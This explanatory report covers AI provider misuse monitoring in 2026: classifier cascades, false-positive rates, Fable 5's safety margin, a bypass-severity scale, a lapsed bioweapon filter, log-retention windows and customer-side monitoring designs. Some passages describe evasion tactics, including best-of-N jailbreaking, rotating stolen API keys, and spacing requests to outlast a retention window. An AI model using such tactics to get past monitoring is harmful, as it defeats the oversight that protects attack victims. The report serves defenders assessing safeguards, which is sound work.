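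The remedy was an *exchange classifier*, which scores the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run, so the researchers put a check that needs less compute in front of it. The final version uses a *linear probe* for this check. A model produces thousands of internal numbers for each token it processes, and the probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. In their worked example, the probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

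The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second stage, where a separate classifier scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe and 0.45 on the classifier, and refuses only if the combined score is high. Because a first-stage flag does not block a request by itself, the probe's threshold can be low.

The table gives results for four systems. A bypass counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

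| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious bypasses per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one-fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. The other gains are less certain. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own build of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The bypass rates are based on 13 cases for the oldest design and two, five and one for the others, so the order of the last three could be due to chance.

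These filters also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few users ask about. Filtering for cyberattacks is harder because the filter has to separate them from a great deal of ordinary programming.

### Why most flags are false

Even a small error rate produces many false flags when attackers are rare. Suppose a hypothetical provider has 10 million sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. A second stage re-examines the flagged sessions and keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

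| | Malicious sessions | Harmless sessions | Share that is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.19% |
| Still flagged after the second | about 85 | about 500 | 15% |

If employees had to check every first-stage flag, they would read about 50,000 private conversations a day to find 95 malicious ones. If they checked only those the second stage also flagged, they would read about 585. However, 15 attackers a day would get through, compared with five using the first stage alone.

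The false-positive rate matters far more here than the catch rate. Raising the share of malicious sessions that the first stage catches from 95% to 99% would add four flags. Cutting the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags from 0.5% to 0.05% would reduce the final number of flagged sessions from 585 to about 135, nearly two-thirds of them malicious. A bank that wants to know how many of its conversations strangers will read should ask for the false-positive rate at the last step before human review.

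The example optimistically assumes that the second stage can clear 99% of the first one's mistakes. If one classifier misclassifies a penetration tester's session, the next may well do so too, for the same reasons. Stages help most when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

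*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports measured results for a different kind of monitor. After each of Claude's responses, Anthropic adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude returns the type of any harm, a priority score for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Because the detection rates are measured against another classifier, they don't account for harm that both systems miss.

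For the hypothetical provider, a 1% rate would mean about 100,000 false flags a day. That would be too many for a filter that blocked people, but these assessments only mark conversations for later investigation, according to Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity*. Reviewers can use the priority score to start with the worst conversations and leave most of the rest unread.

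### Refusal, fallback or action against the account

The right response to a flag depends on how likely the flag is to be wrong and how much a mistake would harm the user. A refusal, which leaves the user without an answer, makes sense when even a weaker model could do harm. Anthropic has long blocked a narrow set of bioweapons questions across its models.

When a filter flags a harmless request by mistake, sending it to a weaker model does less harm than refusing it, so a provider with such a fallback can set a lower threshold for flagging. But the fallback model has to be weak in the flagged subject, and the provider has to check this again whenever it upgrades that model. At launch, Fable 5's flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, but by August they were going to the newer Claude Opus 5. In the September benchmark tests of Fable 5.1, flagged cybersecurity tasks still went to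 Opus 4.8.

Suspending an account harms an innocent user the most, because it also stops all their unrelated work. If the invented provider suspended accounts automatically at the first stage, it would cut off more than 500 harmless sessions for every malicious one. If it waited until after the second stage, the ratio would still be about six to one. A provider therefore needs more evidence to suspend an account than to switch models, which usually means having someone read the conversation. The broader refusals that OpenAI's Astra applies to high-risk users are a milder form of account action, since those users keep the rest of the service.

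### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are harmless, and calls this range of requests the *safety margin*. Only requests that look clearly safe get through. The margin also weakens jailbreaks, because a technique that gets slightly past the filter unlocks requests that were probably harmless anyway, and a stronger one is needed to get dangerous requests through.

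Fable 5 had a larger margin than any earlier Anthropic model, and in biology the margin covered nearly the whole subject. The day after launch, a journalist at *Understanding AI* typed "What is protein?" and was switched to the weaker model, according to its article *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. A day later, the same question got a normal answer.

At the launch fallback rate Anthropic reported, up to 5%, the invented provider would have as many as 500,000 fallback sessions a day, nearly all of them from people with no bad intent. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic defended this trade-off by arguing that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

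A provider can reduce this burden by making the classifier more accurate or by allowing more requests. In August Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to spell out harmless uses, such as interpreting lab results, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered them, so the change helped patients and students far more than research biologists.

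The September figures combine the effects of both methods. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* says users of Claude Code, its programming tool, will see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Part of that reduction comes from a decision to let Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The 60% figure therefore doesn't show how much better the classifier became at telling attackers from defenders.

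Customers also need to check what a provider counts as a false positive. Anthropic's August post counted harmless requests blocked by the safety margin as false positives. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 defines them as uses the classifier "is not intended to block", which excludes anything the company blocks on purpose. Under that definition, a provider can widen the margin, block more harmless work and still report fewer false positives. The same document says that Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at hacking. Interventions per session are safer to compare because they don't depend on the definition.

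### Fixing and scoring a bypass

Anthropic says the technique that Amazon researchers reported before the June export-control order reached only the safety margin. It got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Every other model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

The classifier that Anthropic trained in response blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The company admitted that it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though the announcement gives no figure for the increase. The 99% figure applies only to this technique and is little guide to how well the classifier would block the next one. On the company's own evidence, programmers face more interruptions because Anthropic closed a gap that gave attackers almost nothing new.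 Anthropic probably had little choice, since the model was offline and the government was watching.

The episode also exposed the lack of any agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a serious one. Anthropic proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, that scores a bypass on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already offer.
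- **Breadth:** how many different attack tasks it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people can get hold of it.

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, if Anthropic's comparison with other models is right. Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms a bypass of the most severe kind, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. A shared scale should make it easier to leave a trivial bypass open for a while. But none of the four criteria covers the harm a fix does to legitimate users, and the June case suggests that the decision should take this harm into account.

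The most severe bypass would be a *universal jailbreak*, one technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Before Fable 5's launch, outside testers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for one and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test, so the bounty's result may partly depend on which testers took part.

### Weakened answers that users could not see

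Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that Anthropic did not intend users to notice. When someone asked for help with building frontier language models, the system would make Fable's answer less useful instead of refusing or switching models. It could do this, for example, by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's internal calculations. The system card, quoted by Willison (2026), estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up rival developers who were willing to break its terms of service.

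Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard on page 13 of a 319-page document. Readers found the passage within a day of the launch, and critics objected that researchers testing the model could no longer trust their results. Anthropic relented late on Wednesday, 10 June, the day after launch. It told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using its programming interface would receive a reason. In a statement to WIRED that Willison quotes, the company apologised and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

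Hiding a safeguard has a security benefit. An attacker who sees a block knows to try different wording, while one who gets a poor answer may blame the model. But hiding the safeguard also misleads legitimate users. An engineer whose training code fails can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the provider weakened the answer, and has no reason to appeal.

When interventions are hidden, the provider also loses complaints from wrongly blocked users, which are its best source of information about false positives. For that reason, hidden interventions at a rate of 0.03% could damage trust more than a visible fallback in 5% of sessions.

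### Eleven months without a biology filter

Even a well-tuned classifier can only block requests in the traffic it runs on. Anthropic pays outside contractors to converse with its models and rate the answers, which it uses in training. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological weapons filters did not run on any of this traffic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people generated roughly 133 million exchanges in that time. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors, often without screening that could have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

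The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so nothing reached a reviewer. The public learned of the gap from Anthropic's risk report of 14 August 2026. The previous report, in February, had overlooked the contractor platforms, when the filters were still off. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

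Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message the contractors had sent for signs that anyone had exploited the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the 378 test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have been for either good or bad purposes.

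People therefore read only 92 conversations out of an enormous collection, which is about as little intrusion as such a search could involve. The result is reassuring only to the extent that Sonnet 5's judgement is reliable, because nobody read the conversations it didn't flag. The search was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts.

The company concluded that similar gaps had become more likely. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the main worry, and would suspect that anyone who claimed to have beaten the classifiers might have bypassed them instead. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls the gap a serious incident whatever its outcome, because when the control failed, its logging stopped too. There had been a smaller warning in tests run by Sharma and colleagues, when an apparent universal jailbreak turned out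 to be an implementation bug that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

A provider can look for such gaps without reading conversations, by counting flags separately for each route into the model. At the 0.05% refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on ordinary traffic, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,000 refusals. Contractors' conversations differ from ordinary ones and the filters changed during those months, so the true number could have been much higher or lower, but not zero. The provider would also have found the fault within a day if it had sent a known forbidden request down each route daily and checked that the system both blocked and recorded it.

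## Deciding what to log and how long to keep it

A search like the one Anthropic ran on its contractors' transcripts depends on earlier decisions about what to record and how long to keep it (the *retention window*).

### What a log can hold

Suppose a thief has stolen the bank's API key, the code that lets the bank's software send requests to a model, and is using it to attack other companies. How much the provider can find out depends on what it stores:

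- **Full content** means the prompts and outputs, plus an agent's actions if there are any. An investigator can read what the thief asked for, work out which companies are in danger and warn them. The provider can also search old text again when it learns of a new attack technique.
- **Summaries** might be one sentence per conversation. An investigator can follow a subject from day to day, but has to trust the model that wrote the summaries, and can't recover a detail it left out.
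- **Flags** are classifier results, such as a category and a score. They can reveal that the bank's key has set off the cybersecurity classifier nine times this week. They reveal nothing about requests that looked harmless one at a time.
- **Account and billing data** covers who pays, when requests arrive, from which network addresses and in what volume. A jump in the bank's bill may expose the theft, but not what the thief was doing.

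OpenAI may keep prompts, responses and classifier results in its standard abuse-monitoring logs. Some customers can get approval for Modified Abuse Monitoring, which leaves nearly all content out of those logs. Features that need stored data can still keep that content. Usage statistics and billing information count as system data, not customer content, so a promise to delete content doesn't cover them.

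Account data can reveal misuse without anyone reading a prompt. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how operators linked to Alibaba used Claude's answers to train Alibaba's own models. One pool of nearly 5,000 fake accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and home internet connections. Anthropic uses metadata to find such networks. But only the text of the requests would show that each one also included a fixed instruction telling Claude to write out its reasoning.

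Even a short summary can reveal confidential information. For example, the one-line summary "The bank asked for proof of a flaw in its payment software" reveals that the software may have a flaw.

### Retention terms in 2026

The table compares Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms. The consumer terms come from Anonyome's *Claude privacy* (2026), a comparison on a privacy company's blog, and Field's *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts*. The other terms come from the two companies' own pages.

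| Customer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer (March 2026) | 30 days for users who opt out of training, five years for the rest | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| Business, standard terms | Fable and Mythos models: at least 30 days. Other models: depends on the contract and settings (November 2026) | API: up to 30 days for abuse logs (November 2026). ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare: the customer decides (January 2026) |
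| Business with ZDR | Fable and Mythos models: not by default, though some customers have a temporary option. Other models: available to eligible customers (November 2026) | Available to approved API customers, for supported features (November 2026) |

Some data can be stored even under ZDR. Under OpenAI's terms, a feature that saves whole conversations keeps them until the customer deletes them. Another feature, which speeds up repeated prompts, can leave encrypted data on the processing machine for up to 24 hours. If a model calls an outside company's tool, that company's retention policy applies to whatever the tool receives. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

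OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR for a model by notifying the customer in writing, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep whatever its classifiers flag and let staff read it. The two companies' policies are therefore closer than their public statements suggest. Anthropic removes ZDR from a whole class of models, while OpenAI reserves the right to remove it for particular customers. The difference is still large for a bank with no history of misuse.

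### Harm that shows only across requests

At a briefing in August 2026, OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each question looks like ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for a cyberattack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

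Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that checks each variation separately may treat it as an isolated odd request. But software can send hundreds of prompts quickly, so even a one-day log would probably be enough to detect the attack.

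Stolen keys are harder to detect because the thief's requests arrive under a legitimate customer's name. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacktivist wrote a scanner that searched public software packages for exposed API keys and checked which ones worked. Another program then rotated requests among the working keys so that the traffic blended in with their owners' traffic. According to Anthropic, the campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. Another attacker, linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, used one stolen key for about three weeks. The victims included a French retail chain.

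A thief who rotates among stolen keys adds little volume to each one, which makes billing data less useful for detecting the theft. The key owners' logs may not help either. If a bank records prompts as they leave its network, its logs won't include those that a thief sends to the provider from somewhere else.

In describing the two cases, Anthropic doesn't explain how it noticed the stolen keys or whether their owners had zero data retention. In its August risk report, as summarised by rud.is, the company says it caught several attacks through compromised accounts or keys only by looking across many requests. This supports keeping logs, but it doesn't show how much misuse a provider would miss without them. One campaign lasted a month, which also shows that logs are useful only if the provider searches them in time.

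A fraud case shows more clearly why single exchanges can mislead. A China-based studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play product, and according to Anthropic, the deception was not visible inside any exchange. The activity looked quite different from ordinary role-play when the operator's thousands of personas were viewed together.

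There is also evidence that people use ZDR to hide their activity. In May, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application that proposed making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a ZDR service to conceal what its customers wrote. Its developers programmed through other accounts without ZDR, and Anthropic learned that they were building a system to send a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse.

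With retention, Anthropic would have seen more of what those scientists were doing. But the classifier blocked the original request without a log, and the log did not keep the operator away. The operator returned within days of Anthropic banning the accounts, and the scientists continued to reach Claude through zero data retention (ZDR) partners.

### How long the window needs to be

A hypothetical attacker splits a plan across four requests, sent on days 1, 6, 11 and 16. Each request looks harmless on its own, and the provider's detector can identify the plan only if all four are stored at the same time.

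With a 30-day window, the detector has all four requests on day 16 and raises an alarm. With a 7-day window, it has only the requests from days 11 and 16, and with ZDR, only the one it is processing. A window of just over 15 days would be enough in this case.

An attacker who knows the window can avoid detection by slowing down. Four requests span three gaps, so the detector misses them if the gaps add up to at least the length of the window. Avoiding a 30-day window takes 10 days between requests, and avoiding a 7-day window takes two and a third days.

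| Provider keeps content for | Related requests in store on day 16 | Shortest gap that avoids detection | Time needed to send 40 requests undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4 | 10 days | 390 days |
| 7 days | 2 | 2⅓ days | 91 days |
| Not at all (ZDR) | 1 | None | No minimum |

A longer window therefore forces an attacker to ask questions more slowly to avoid detection, and few criminals would want to spend more than a year on 40 questions. But this works only if the detector can link the requests. An attacker who spreads them over four accounts can go faster unless the provider works out that the accounts are connected.

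Many of the attacks in Anthropic's threat report were much faster than this invented one. ShinyHunters affiliates went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Another criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in around four days. A detector may need only a few days of traffic to catch attackers who work that fast.

A longer log is more clearly useful after someone has noticed the attack. If the provider discovers a stolen key after three weeks of misuse, a 7-day log covers only the last week. A 30-day log covers all three weeks, so the provider can also identify and warn the early victims.

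### What a longer window exposes

At a steady rate of use, a 30-day log holds about 4.3 times as much content as a 7-day log. If the bank sends 20,000 prompts a day, a thief who copies the whole log gets 600,000 prompts with 30-day retention, compared with 140,000 with 7-day retention.

The difference shrinks if the intruder stays. Someone who goes unnoticed for a month can copy the existing log and each new day's entries. The longer window then exposes 60 days of content and the shorter one 37, a ratio of about 1.6. Under ZDR there is no store to copy, so the intruder would have to capture requests while the provider is processing them.

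Dishonest employees, as well as outsiders, could misuse the log, and a court can order a company to preserve it.

A provider could reduce the exposure by keeping full text for a week and summaries for a month. In the invented case, four summaries that name the same target might be enough to alert the provider. But if it learned of a new jailbreak on day 20, it could not search prompts more than a week old for the exact wording. Keeping only flags would take less space and reveal less, but it would fail here because no single request looked harmful enough to flag.

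### Anthropic's June 2026 rule

Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for its strongest models on 9 June 2026, the day it launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The rule applies to *covered models*, those that Anthropic considers a substantial advance on earlier generations and a greater risk if misused. By late November, the list had six models: versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Claude Opus 5.5 was not on it, so eligible customers could still use that model with zero data retention. The published definition has no measurable threshold, so customers can't easily predict whether the next model will be covered.

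Little changed for consumers or for businesses on standard terms, because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations that had negotiated zero data retention. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) warned that using either model would void such an agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. A customer that objected had to use another model.

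The rule also covers models used through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the stored text stays in that company's cloud. On Microsoft's service, a customer with ZDR has to set up a separate subscription for covered models. Customers who buy directly from Anthropic can turn on retention for a single workspace, so a bank could let one team try Fable 5 and keep ZDR for everyone else.

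Anthropic promised to use the retained data only for safety and not to train new Claude models on it. It also expected the data to help reduce false positives. By default, no employee can read a conversation. A small group of approved reviewers can do so through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags the conversation, and each viewing goes into a log that they cannot alter. Eligible organisations can add a *customer-managed key*, an encryption key that they hold. Nobody can read the stored content without it.

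The system automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless Anthropic has flagged it, is investigating it or has a legal duty to keep it. Under its general policy, Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis on DeepLearning.AI's website. This exception probably affects security teams most, because their legitimate requests often trigger flags and contain the kind of text a bank would least want exposed.

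Like security customers using Mythos 5.2, some Fable customers have a temporary exception. By late November, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications until they could move to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Anthropic's customer-hosted monitoring. Anthropic can change or withdraw this option, including in response to misuse.

### Objections and costs

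The day after the launch, Reuters, citing The Verge, reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the data retention rule (PYMNTS, *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy*). Microsoft was worried about staff sharing confidential information with the model and told them to use Microsoft's own alternatives (TechRadar, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*). It continued to offer Fable 5 to business customers (The Free Press Journal).

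These accounts all rely on The Verge's article, and they describe a pause for legal review, not a final refusal. Microsoft isn't necessarily being inconsistent by selling the model while restricting it internally, because each customer can make its own judgment about its data. Still, if Microsoft's lawyers needed time to review the rule, a company with fewer lawyers would probably find the review harder.

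DeepLearning.AI's analysis reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5, without giving a number, and that the ARC Prize Foundation would not run its private test questions on it. It also distinguishes a promise not to train on customers' data from a promise not to have the data at all. A hospital or law firm may have made the second, stronger promise to its own clients.

Companies can also come under the rule through their suppliers. Forrester warned that any software vendor could switch to a Mythos-class model overnight, before its customers had assessed the model. A bank that has avoided Fable 5 might then find that a supplier is sending the bank's documents to it, and that they are stored for 30 days.

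In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Anthropic wrote that the rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also saw real risks to its business, especially if competitors did not follow. Companies rarely publish reasons for customers to leave, so the admission suggests that Anthropic believes its own argument, though it doesn't show that the argument is right.

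OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, did not follow it in requiring retention. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 19 August, argues that compulsory retention conflicts with many organisations' security obligations and with their commitments to the people they serve. OpenAI accepted that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and previewed Private Safety Processing as a way to look for them without letting its staff read the content. According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win over unhappy Anthropic customers. OpenAI had a commercial reason to object to compulsory retention, but by then both companies agreed that checking one request at a time was not enough.

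### Where the 30 days come from

Anthropic's help pages explain why it wants to compare requests over time, but not why it needs 30 days to do so. None of its published cases compares what the company would have caught by keeping logs for 7, 30 or 90 days.

The 30-day figure may simply have been carried over from existing retention terms. *Data input controls and audit*, an earlier Anthropic help page, told business customers that the company would delete their prompts and outputs within 30 days unless they agreed otherwise. OpenAI keeps its standard API logs for up to 30 days. Under those terms, 30 days is normally the maximum time the provider will keep the text, whereas for covered models it is the minimum.

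Forrester noted that the retention period matches one in a White House executive order on AI companies sharing models with the government before release. It suggested that safety monitoring and possible government visibility had become closely related. The matching number of days is weak evidence of a link, because the order, as Forrester describes it, concerns access to models, not to customers' conversations.

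An investigation by Anthropic gives some support for keeping logs for about a month. The company recently searched 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it regards as adversarial and found roughly 35 separate research efforts, some with notable potential for harm. A month of records can therefore reveal organised work that single requests might not, though Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 35 would have appeared in the final week alone. The search also reduced the confidentiality of harmless work, since most of the efforts were ordinary civilian science.

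Anthropic could test shorter windows by rerunning its detectors on past cases with only the last 1, 7 or 14 days of text. If the detectors caught nearly everything with 7 days that they catch with 30, Anthropic could delete text after 7 days with little loss to detection. Testing a longer window is harder because most of the older text is gone. Anthropic could learn from a 30-day log that 30 days is more than enough, but not how many slower attackers the log missed.

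Customers have reason to ask for that test even if they eventually hold the logs themselves. The Stack reported in August that the 30-day requirement would probably remain after Anthropic handed storage over to customers. A bank would then have to protect a month of prompts on its own systems, although nobody has publicly justified keeping them that long.

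## Monitoring content that the provider cannot read

Moving the log onto the bank's own systems changes who can read it, but a program must still read it to detect an attack spread over many requests. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that keeping text from a company's employees is different from keeping it from the company's systems. OpenAI and Anthropic both now offer designs in which the provider's software scans the text but its staff do not read it. OpenAI is also testing a design that comes closer to keeping the text from its systems.

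### Keys that the customer holds

Both companies offer customer-managed keys to some customers. In OpenAI's version, a data key generated by OpenAI encrypts the content, and a master key held by a key service in the bank's own cloud account encrypts the data key. In systems built this way, the provider's software must send a request to the bank's key service each time it needs to decrypt something, so the bank can record the requests and refuse them.

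According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, a customer's key protects only data written after it takes effect, and the customer can't later remove or replace it. About an hour after the customer disables the key, Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data. If the customer deletes the key, the data is permanently lost.

While the key is active, the provider's software can still read everything it has permission to unlock. The bank gains a record of each use of the key, the ability to disable it, and protection against someone who steals the storage without it. Disabling the key also stops any scanner that depends on it. A customer that was misusing a model could disable its key when it expected trouble, and the provider's main remedy would be to cut off the service.

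### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026 as an addition to ZDR. For the bank, it would work like this:

1. The bank's software sends a request, and OpenAI's existing classifiers check that single exchange.
2. The prompt and answer stay on infrastructure the bank controls. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own servers, locked with the bank's key.
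3. OpenAI's automated systems compare related exchanges. They look for people who repeatedly probe the safeguards or coordinate across accounts, and for agents that carry on after someone has told them to stop.
4. If the systems find a problem, the bank receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The bank can investigate in its own records, and can share the relevant content with OpenAI if it wants to appeal.

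OpenAI planned to start the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September. The rollout began on schedule, according to iXBT's Russian report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки*, and by late November OpenAI required the system for ZDR projects that wanted GPT-6 Cyber. The white paper was meant to explain how OpenAI's software would read data that its staff could not. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had explained this about its own system when DeepLearning.AI published its comparison in early September. Late-November coverage, such as a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, still described Private Safety Processing only as automated review that doesn't require staff to handle the content.

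### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September and opened a public beta on 23 November. It applies the 30-day retention rule of June 2026 to storage that the customer owns. If the bank uses Fable 5.2 under EFS, the data takes this route:

1. The bank sends a request, and the real-time classifiers run as usual.
2. The service writes an encrypted record to the bank's own Amazon or Google storage and promptly deletes its temporary copy. The record can include the prompt, the answer and the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026). The bank holds the encryption key and sets the access rules.
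3. Automated monitoring examines the stored records together. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* explains that on Amazon Bedrock and Google's own managed service, the cloud company operates the safeguards and the data never leaves its environment.
4. If the monitoring finds a risk, it creates a *Safety Case*. This gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifying numbers of the flagged transcripts, but no prompts or answers.
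5. The bank's security team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. For customers on Anthropic's own platform, Abdullahi, in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, gives a limit of seven calendar days.

Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Bloomberg that the software would do "occasional 15-minute scans" (Metz). Each scan may not compare all 30 days of stored text. Help Net Security noted in September that Anthropic had not disclosed how long a rolling window its systems analyse, and an attacker would need to stay quiet only for that long.

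Accounts differ on what reaches Anthropic. According to the September announcement, flags go "directly to the customer", which Help Net Security took to mean that nobody at Anthropic reads the signal. Turow said in November that Anthropic would also get an alert, without access to the related data. According to Abdullahi, too, Anthropic receives monitoring metadata. The November accounts are more likely to be right, since they describe the product that launched, and Anthropic would need to know about a case before asking for a report on it. Anthropic's older ZDR terms also let it keep classifier results.

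The bank should therefore assume that Anthropic learns when its scanner has flagged something, and probably what kind of thing. This is far less information than the text contains, but several alerts about stolen credentials could reveal a break-in at the bank before it is ready to announce it.

Help Net Security reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies once the data has reached the customer. But Anthropic's *API and data retention*, which lists EFS as one of its zero-retention arrangements, also warns that Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years "even with ZDR". It makes no exception for EFS. This warning may predate EFS, but flagged text is what the bank would least like Anthropic to keep, so the bank's contract should state whether Anthropic may keep it.

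The two accounts also seem to differ on whether the bank can read its own records. Exame reports that the customer's staff cannot read the sealed data directly, while Abdullahi says the same staff review flagged transcripts. Both can be true if the bank keeps a readable copy of its own traffic and uses the transcript numbers to find the right conversation. But if a thief used the bank's key from outside its network, the bank would have no copy of the thief's prompts and would need some way to open the sealed record. A plausible reason for Anthropic to seal the records is that they may contain Claude's reasoning, which the operators linked to Alibaba went to some trouble to extract.

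### Proving which software is running

Under both designs the bank relies on the provider's word that only the scanner reads the text. *Confidential computing*, which processes data inside isolated hardware that even the machine's operator cannot look into, can replace part of that trust with a technical check. The check is called *remote attestation*, and it proves to a distant computer which software the isolated hardware is running. A typical exchange has five steps:

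1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. As software loads into this area, the processor calculates a *measurement*, a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters even one character of the program.
3. The bank's computer sends a random number. The chip signs that number and the measurement with a secret key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The random number stops a cheat from replaying an old answer.
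4. The bank's computer checks the signature and compares the measurement with a list of software it accepts.
5. If both checks succeed, it encrypts the prompt so that only the software in the protected area can open it.

Apple, Google and Meta already run AI services on this principle. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to handle. It publishes the software its servers run so that researchers can inspect it, and iPhones send requests only to servers whose software is on the public list. Meta built Private Processing for AI features in WhatsApp, and Google followed with Private AI Compute.

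The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that these systems have real privacy benefits and also help developers, because the isolated hardware makes a model's weights harder to steal. But it warns that they don't offer the same guarantee as end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and the recipient can read a message. Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, the outside companies that relay the traffic and whatever system monitors for abuse.

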